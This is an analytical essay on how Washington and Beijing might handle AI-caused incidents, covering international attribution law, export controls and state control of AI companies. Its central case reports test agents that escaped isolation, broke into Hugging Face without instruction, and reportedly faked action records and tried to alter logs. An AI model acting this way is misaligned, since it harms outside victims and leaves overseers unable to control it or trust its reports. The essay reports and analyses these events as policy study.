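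The other reading is that these announcements happened to come when both governments had reason to avoid a confrontation. Trump and Xi met in May and again in September of 2026, and both wanted the meetings to go well. Beijing kept its penalties in reserve and sought a "win-win" tone. Washington was also dealing with a war in Iran, which Trump planned to discuss with Xi, and had little to gain from a second confrontation. An official who wanted a harder response to Mythos would have had to justify disrupting a summit.

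R1 is partial evidence against this second reading. It came out when no summit was near and relations were getting worse. Within three months the United States had raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent and China had retaliated, yet R1 played little part in the dispute. But this was a trade war in which neither side expected a military attack, and R1 was a model from the weaker side that Americans could inspect. Its reception is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a closed American model during a military standoff.

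The two governments continued to criticize each other in the weeks before their summits. The White House issued its memo on distillation three weeks before the May meeting, and the three American agencies published their advisory about two weeks before the September one. Chen Yixin's article came out between the advisory and Xi's arrival. The meetings seem to have restrained the governments' actions more than their statements.

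Four cases without a crisis are also too few to prove much. If each release had an independent 50 percent chance of causing a crisis, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that none of the four did. Adding all the less noticed launches since 2025 provides more evidence, but less than their number suggests. If fifty launches each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a crisis, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that none did. But in one important respect the actual launches amount to a single test, because all of them took place while Washington and Beijing were at peace over Taiwan.

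Companies in the United States and China release new models every few weeks, and governments mostly ignore them. The state of relations between the two countries is likely to matter much more when officials regard a model as a weapon, as it did when Korean airliners strayed into Soviet airspace in 1978 and 1983. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives visited Taipei, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and canceled several sets of military talks with the United States. Had Anthropic announced Mythos that week, the two governments would have had no summit to protect, and Chinese commanders might have wondered whether American hackers were already inside their networks.

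The conditions that helped in 2026 may not last long. Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months when the September meeting ended (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*).

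## Who answers when a company's AI agents attack foreign systems or its models leak?

None of the four AI announcements damaged anyone's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and for about a week nobody knew whose agents they were. Both companies are American, so the breach caused no dispute between states, but it is the best evidence of how such an attack might look to a foreign government.

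### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model could exploit software flaws. The company never meant to release the stronger model, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents found a way out. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to do, because it seemed likely to hold the answers to the test.

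Casar (2026), a member of Congress who questioned OpenAI about the breach, wrote that about 1,200 agents worked together and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a few accounts at other services and parts of OpenAI's own network.

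Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and it announced the attack on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model it used or who was running it.

The agents had compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed the unusual behavior on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. OpenAI itself thus identified its agents as the source about nine days after the first intrusion. In 1962, by comparison, Kennedy could explain Maultsby's flight to Khrushchev within about a day.

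Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Martin reported that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. A Chinese bank or port in the same position would probably not get such access.

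OpenAI's first account was incomplete. The company disclosed other affected services a week later, and in late August it published a technical report showing that it had missed earlier warnings. Casar dated the first unauthorized internet access to May 26 and wrote that the tests had continued after OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. In September, researchers said the agents had been probing Hugging Face itself since May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). A president who had relayed the company's July account to a foreign leader would have had to correct it several times, and each correction would have looked like an admission.

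A company's records should help two governments establish what happened, but the records in this case had weaknesses. Casar wrote that investigators had found AI agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. The outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during tests.

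### Who told which government?

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but did not say publicly which agencies. Paganini's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI realized that its own agent was responsible. For several days, then, the American government knew about the break-in but not that an American company had caused it.

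OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its July 21 announcement, according to an anonymous source cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own to hack another tech firm* (2026). Two days later, a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed it. When members of Congress asked whether the company had shared information with any government agency, its August 31 reply named none. These accounts mention no early warning to a foreign government.

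OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the July breach. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have such laws, but Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that these probably did not cover the breach. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that the breach met all of these conditions, and OpenAI held the facts needed to settle the question.

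If a foreign ministry had asked Washington on July 15 whether an American company was behind an attack like this one, a truthful official would have said the government did not know. A rival government could easily have taken that answer as evasion.

### The European Commission's response

In October the European Commission directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, nearly five months after the breach, it had not announced a formal case.

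Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face. But the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during that research. Lawyers have disputed whether the law covers this (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

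The Commission can treat the matter as product regulation because both companies do business in Europe and would lose money by ignoring the Commission. China has much less commercial leverage because neither company serves the Chinese market. Beijing would probably complain to Washington, turning a question about a company's safety practices into a dispute between governments.

### Leaks and thefts

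Companies have also lost information about their models, and sometimes the models themselves. A hacker broke into OpenAI's systems in 2023, and executives told staff that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which relays a New York Times report. They may have been right, but the company decided on its own whether the hacker worked for a foreign state, which is normally a job for an intelligence service.

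Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly building a business in China. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The United States could therefore punish Ding severely without accusing the Chinese government of anything.

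After Meta's LLaMA weights appeared online in 2023, two American senators wrote to the company asking how it had assessed the risk. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models, and apparently no government reacted. These cases were less serious than the most dangerous one, in which a foreign state steals the weights of a leading closed model.

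In a stranger case, a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 and an interview Treasury Secretary Bessent gave Axios on October 3. Both accounts come from the American side, and Bessent had been threatening Chinese AI developers with sanctions since July, so he had a reason to publicize anything that embarrassed one of them. If the Ministry of State Security had discovered the transfer first, it might well have suspected an American intelligence operation. Beijing would have had little basis for a complaint under international law, because there is no general ban on spying and a company that merely receives data has not broken into anything. Its most obvious remedy would have been against Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, which is under Chinese jurisdiction.

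### When a company's act counts as a state's

International law mainly binds states. To hold the United States responsible for an attack by a company's agents, a victim government would first have to show that the United States itself had done something. The rules of legal attribution determine whether an act legally counts as a state's. Proof that an attack came from OpenAI's servers would not by itself show that the American government had acted.

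The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments generally accept the main rules on attribution as binding custom. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and ministries, and for bodies that use governmental powers it has given them by law. It is not responsible for a company merely because the company is headquartered in its territory. Without this limit, each government would be responsible for every crime its citizens committed abroad.

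The same accident would therefore have different legal consequences at a government laboratory than at a company. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If the agents that entered Hugging Face had belonged to the Air Force, the break-in would have been an act of the United States, even if commanders had not expected it. The law has no special category for AI agents, and the simplest view is that they are tools of whoever runs them.

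Private conduct can still count as a state's act under Article 8 if the people involved act on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control." The leading judgment on how much control this requires is the 1986 decision by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had helped finance, train, arm and organize the Contra rebels. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. But it did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan harbors, because the United States paid the men who laid them and they acted on its instructions.

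By that standard, Pentagon contracts with an AI company don't come close to making the company's accidents acts of the United States. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser standard, under which "overall control" of an organized armed group was enough, but the ICJ declined to follow it in 2007. The case would be harder if an American agency had asked the company to run the test. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The answer could change if officials were directing the test as it ran.

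Article 11 covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. Praising or sympathizing with a private act is not enough. On November 4, 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ found too little evidence that they had acted for the Iranian state when they stormed the building. Two weeks after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, declared that the embassy and the hostages would remain as they were until the United States handed over the former shah. The court held that this approval had turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran.

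### A state's own duty to prevent harm

A government can break the law through inaction even if the attack is not its own act. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. The best-known source is the Corfu Channel case of 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania watched the nearby coast closely and must have known about the mines, but had warned no one.

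The court did not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But because a victim cannot easily gather evidence in another country, it allowed more use of circumstantial proof. It also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty three weeks after the explosions, when the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to collect the mines as evidence. A government that broke into an American data center to find out who had attacked it would face much the same objection.

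The Trail Smelter case shows that a private company's operations can create a duty for its government. For years, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that Canada had to make sure the smelter stopped causing such damage, and they set rules for running it. Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance, and everyone knew where the fumes came from.

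Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, agreed at the United Nations on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. France, Germany and the Netherlands have since argued that a legal duty exists. Britain and Israel have doubted this, and the United States has avoided endorsing such a duty.

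Even supporters of the duty disagree about what a state has to know. Many lawyers think the duty applies if the state should have known of the operation. The 2017 edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, rejected a general duty to monitor networks. States have accepted wider responsibility for private activity in space under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

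### When a victim may respond

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state broke the law first. China might, for example, suspend an aviation agreement with the United States or interfere with an American server. The International Law Commission's articles attach several conditions:

- The target must be a state that is responsible for a wrongful act.
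- The purpose must be to make that state comply with the law or repair the harm, not to punish it.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve the threat or use of force.
- The victim must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

A government that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If it has misjudged who was responsible, it has itself broken the law.

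A government needs no legal excuse to expel diplomats, cancel talks or ban a company's products, as long as it has not promised not to. It can also plead necessity, even if no one has done wrong. But it must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that the action did not seriously harm another state's essential interests.

### If a company's agents disabled a Chinese port

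Suppose an American company is testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents escape the test environment and disable the computers that run a large Chinese container port. The cranes stop for four days, but nobody is hurt. On the second day, Chinese investigators trace the attack to a data center in Virginia.

If Washington knew nothing of the attack, China would have a weak claim against the United States, because no official directed the agents and the government could not have stopped an attack it did not know about. Chinese prosecutors could open a criminal case against the company's staff, although the two countries have no extradition treaty, and could request evidence under a mutual legal assistance agreement in force since 2001. The port could sue for its losses. Beijing could ban the company or call off a round of talks, but it could not lawfully take countermeasures against the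 United States. If the agents were still active and Washington could not be reached in time, China might plead necessity for a narrow operation to cut off the server.

Washington would know about the attack as soon as China called, and failing to act after that could breach its own duty. Beijing might also argue that Washington should have seen the danger earlier, since three American companies admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had attacked outsiders during tests. That is a good political argument but a less certain legal one, because Washington could know that tests can go wrong without knowing that this one had.

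Now suppose the company had warned an American agency a week earlier that agents were escaping from its tests, and the agency had done nothing. China could then claim that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence, which would make it responsible for the agency's inaction rather than for the attack itself. China could demand an end to the attack, assurances that it wouldn't happen again, and compensation for the harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. Washington would probably reply that no such duty binds states in cyberspace. China could cite the 2015 norm, but no court ruling has settled the question. If China was right, it could take proportionate countermeasures against the United States after demanding action, or immediately if the port was still in danger.

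The result would be harder to predict if Washington defended the company. An official who called the attack an accident, praised the company's cooperation and refused to hand over its engineers would not be adopting the attack. An official who said the operation would continue until China stopped hacking American networks would come close to doing what Khomeini did. The attack could then count as an American act, and China could respond to the whole injury. If a president shrugged off the port attack as Trump shrugged off Xi's complaint about American hacking in May 2026, Chinese leaders would have to interpret his response that same day, though lawyers could argue for years over whether it amounted to adoption.

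China could lawfully use force only in self-defense against an armed attack. A cyberattack that idled a port's cranes for four days without causing deaths or physical damage would probably not qualify, whoever was responsible, although France has argued that a cyberattack could qualify if it caused considerable economic damage. If the port served naval vessels during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing would see the attack differently, though the legal test would change little.

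### How long the answers take

Two earlier cases suggest how long a government might have to wait to learn who was behind an attack. In February 1998, hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. The intruders turned out to be two California teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and disrupted ports that the Danish shipping company Maersk operated around the world. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

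| Case | What people had to establish | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Whose agents had broken in | About nine days from the first intrusion |
| Pentagon intrusions, 1998 | That the hackers were teenagers, not Iraqis | About three weeks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | That Russia's military was responsible, as London and Washington stated publicly | Nearly eight months |
| Tehran hostages | Whether Iran was responsible | Nearly six months from Washington's application to the court |
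| Nicaragua | Whether the Contras' acts were American acts | More than two years from the application |
| Corfu Channel | Whether Albania was responsible | Two and a half years from the explosions |

China and the United States might never get a judgment, because neither accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction and both would normally have to agree before the court could hear a case about the port. A favorable ruling would not guarantee that the losing state would comply. Iran held the hostages for another eight months after the court ordered their release, and the United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment.

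When an attack shuts down a country's port, its government needs to know whether the attack is over, whether power stations are next and whether the intruders are preparing the way for a military operation. It cares whether anyone in Washington gave the order mainly because the answer is evidence about those dangers. Learning that the agents had acted without orders might not reassure it if they were still running and their owner couldn't stop them.

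Still, governments do sometimes wait, or distinguish criminals from the state they operate in. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq in 1998. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast. Within three days President Biden said that there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with hackers on its territory. He was in effect invoking due diligence without accusing Moscow of the attack. Ransomware gangs were already familiar, though, and this one wanted money. Chinese officials have less experience with AI agents that attack a stranger's network to pass a test, and might find the true explanation hard to believe.

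The law could help in the first hours of a crisis, even if the legal answer came much later. A victim state must demand action before taking countermeasures, which gives it a reason to call the other government, and the distinction between a company's act and a state's act lets its leaders wait without seeming to surrender. But the rule on knowledge creates an awkward incentive for the other government, because an agency that closely monitors a company's tests is more likely to learn of an escape and therefore more likely to be responsible for failing to stop it. A cautious government lawyer might prefer that the agency know less, even though a president would need its information to explain the attack to Beijing.

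## How far do Washington and Beijing control their AI companies?

A president explaining an attack like the one on Hugging Face to a foreign leader could share only what American officials knew about the company's systems. Federal law requires companies to tell officials very little. The government has stronger powers to stop a company than to find out what it is doing, and in 2026 it used several of them against Anthropic.

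### What Washington sees before a release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order meant to give officials an earlier look at the strongest models. It gave several agencies sixty days to design a framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can show the government a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The agencies also had to develop secret tests of a model's skill at cyber operations. The NSA director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models."

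Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves medicines. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. That would have been a heavy burden for companies that now replace their products quickly. One tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading company's major releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

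The framework omits much that could matter in a crisis. Its tests cover only cyber skills, so a model unusually good at designing weapons might not qualify. The thirty days also depend on a planned release, and companies do not plan to release every model they build. The stronger of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was for research only.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration imposed a compulsory one. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

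On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect a global kill switch in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

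The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. In his own letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

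Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Export law had treated transferring software to a foreigner as an export, but not the use of software that stays on an American server. The department had said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it.

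No court had ruled on the argument when the department lifted the controls on June 30. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, but its case was still pending. Lutnick had already exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments in return.

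The episode also made government requests to other companies less voluntary. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government had no general power to require this, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product in one evening. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step.

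Washington can stop a closed model very quickly because the company runs it on its own computers and obeys American courts. The government seems much worse at knowing when to stop one. It had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5, then learned of the problem from another company after the launch.

### A company that refused its own government

The administration had been fighting Anthropic on a different question since the autumn of 2025. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. The department argued that a supplier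 should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors would never "hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

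Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. He did not use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president make companies put defense orders first. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a company to change its product or its terms.

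Other emergency powers have limits too. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many dealings with foreigners, but courts stopped Trump from using it to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020, partly because the act protects the exchange of information. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although American soldiers were fighting in Korea.

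The courts disagreed over the supply chain label. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It found the official justification weak, noting that the department had kept negotiating with the company after supposedly judging it a danger. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on a separate designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

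A foreign analyst could draw opposite conclusions from this. An American company had defied the president and the military and then sued them, which suggests that it is not an arm of the state. But the California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. Since March 2025, the department had been using versions built for national security work, under rules that already permitted offensive cyber operations. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the Pentagon's forces were using Claude in operations in Iran even while the Pentagon was punishing the company.

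Axios observed that by June the US government had listed Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use and restricted it as too dangerous for foreigners. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington had no settled policy toward the company and would use whatever means it had.

### What can Beijing see and stop?

China requires much more before a launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with thousands of questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Asia Experts Forum's *AI and New Geopolitics* contrasts this with an American habit of deploying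 first and regulating later.

Registration gives Beijing only limited control over whether its companies' models alarm other states. The rules protect the Chinese public from banned information, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to that public. A model can pass every test on political content and still be very good at breaking into foreign networks.

Other rules give the state more useful knowledge. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet uses, and told its American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly told the government. After that penalty, an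 AI company that found flaws on the scale that Mythos did would have good reason to report them to the government promptly.

The Communist Party also has organizations inside most large companies, and a 2017 law requires every firm to help the intelligence services. State investors have bought small stakes with special rights in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Few Chinese executives have publicly challenged the government since.

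Even so, Chinese companies sometimes surprise their government. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and they later fined it about $1.2 billion. Beijing punished Didi far more severely than Washington has punished any AI company, but only after the sale.

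Beijing also has influence through funding. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that leading Chinese AI developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. But this support is not part of a single national project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, which a state-led effort to build human-level AI would need. The government's main AI plan aims to spread the technology through industry, and Chinese scientists disagree about which kind of AI to pursue. The companies also compete fiercely, so one that delayed a release for diplomatic reasons would lose customers to the others.

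The most serious limit on Beijing's control is the release of model weights, which is partly its own choice. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI industry with "international influence," and the leading companies publish their models' weights. In September 2026, according to the House report, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as the Mythos preview. Anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report also describes an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

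If Seoul had asked Beijing to stop that attacker from using the model, even arresting DeepSeek's managers would not have affected any existing copy. Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic's models ran only where Anthropic allowed them to. In this respect the American government has more control over a defiant company with a closed model than the Chinese government has over an obedient one with an open model. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, which would give it similar control over future versions.

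### Are the companies powers of their own?

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, argued in the journal Foreign Affairs in 2021 that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers in their own right. He wrote that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over a digital space that regulators cannot fully reach. On this view, diplomats who deal only with governments leave out some of the main participants.

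AI has strengthened parts of Bremmer's case. Segal, who cites Bremmer, notes that the American government spent about $3.3 billion on nonmilitary AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. AI companies also understand their models better than any regulator does, and could cut a weak state off from AI during a dispute over taxes. The Pentagon kept seeking a contract with a company it had just banned, which also supports Bremmer's case.

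Critics such as the political scientist Stephen Walt replied that states still hold the decisive means of coercion. They have armies, police and courts, and every company's staff and buildings are on some state's territory. The events of 2026 also support this reply. Anthropic complied with Lutnick's letter the same evening, although it thought the order was mistaken and its legal basis doubtful. It fought the Pentagon in the government's own courts. Earlier, in China, Jack Ma could not save his share sale even though he controlled one of the world's largest financial companies.

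The disagreement is partly about which kind of power matters. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish between the power over violence, over markets and over rights that governments and corporations gain from AI. Bremmer's thesis is most persuasive about markets and least about violence. Strong states can coerce the companies on their territory, but a small country that depends on a foreign company's AI may have little leverage over that company.

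The debate leaves out timing, which matters in a crisis. Korean Air Lines was never a power in its own right, but flight 007 still caused a confrontation. A government may be too late to stop a much weaker company because it does not know what the company is about to do. The British Empire was far stronger than Rhodes's company, but Jameson was already in the Transvaal when London disowned him.

### How each side describes the other's firms

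A government reacts to the control it believes a rival has over its AI companies, which may differ from the control the rival actually has. The American advisory on distillation of September 8, 2026, was fairly careful about how much control it attributed to Beijing. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the NSA, the FBI and CISA wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness." Awareness does not mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns, and "likely" leaves even the awareness uncertain. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarized the practice as one that China's leaders tacitly encouraged but did not direct.

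Beijing's awareness of the copying would not by itself make it an act of the Chinese state under the law of attribution, but it would support a complaint that Beijing had failed to stop it. The charge that Beijing knew is also hard to disprove, because a government that registers AI services, places party members in companies and monitors the internet will find it difficult to persuade anyone that it had not noticed years of large-scale copying.

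The House report went further in its foreword, which says that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing" and compares their products with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers installed widely before Congress paid to have it removed. The substantial evidence of subsidies and official encouragement shows that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread, but not that officials decide what each company releases or when. The reported discussion about restricting foreign access suggests that companies have had considerable freedom so far. The two committees were also arguing for limits on Chinese AI, so they had reason to stress the state's role.

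Chinese commentators likewise describe American companies as working with their government. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats the distillation charges as coordinated action by the American government and industry. It points out that American companies had shared information about the copying through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and that a White House memo followed in April. The state-linked social media account Yuyuantantian had made a similar charge about Anthropic in August.

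Chinese analysts can point to real evidence for such views. Trump's June order gives the NSA, which spies on China, a central role in testing the best American models before their public release. The companies have also often presented their work as part of a national struggle. Transformer reports that OpenAI's comments on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times. In 2017, according to the same article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge secret project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A Chinese official who read about it might be less sure, and might think OpenAI was asking to become a state project.

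### What AlphaGo did to Chinese military writing

The best quantitative evidence that a government treats a foreign company's success as a state's success comes from the study of AlphaGo that Patell and Guest cite. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to test whether AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 led the People's Liberation Army to write more about AI.

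Xiao found a significant increase in Chinese military publications on AI after AlphaGo, and called its release a "Sputnik moment" for China. Military interest in AI was probably rising anyway, so comparing the years before and after AlphaGo's match would prove little. Xiao therefore used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event. The researcher takes several comparison groups that the event should not have affected and weights them so that their combined trend closely follows the group of interest up to the event. Any gap that opens afterward is the estimated effect.

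Publication counts show how much attention the army paid to AI, but not what its researchers thought AlphaGo meant. The evidence that they connected DeepMind with American power comes from Xiao's separate, qualitative analysis. A 2017 article on the legal and security site Lawfare supports that analysis, describing high-level military seminars in China that followed the AlphaGo matches.

The estimate holds only if nothing else raised Chinese military interest in AI at the same time. That condition is hard to meet, because the Pentagon was then promoting its "Third Offset Strategy," a plan to preserve America's military lead through new technology. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an employee of a state electronics company who cited this strategy as a reason for China to catch up urgently. The Chinese government also announced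 a national AI plan in July 2017, which brought more money for AI research. AlphaGo may have contributed to that plan, so its effects are hard to separate from the plan's.

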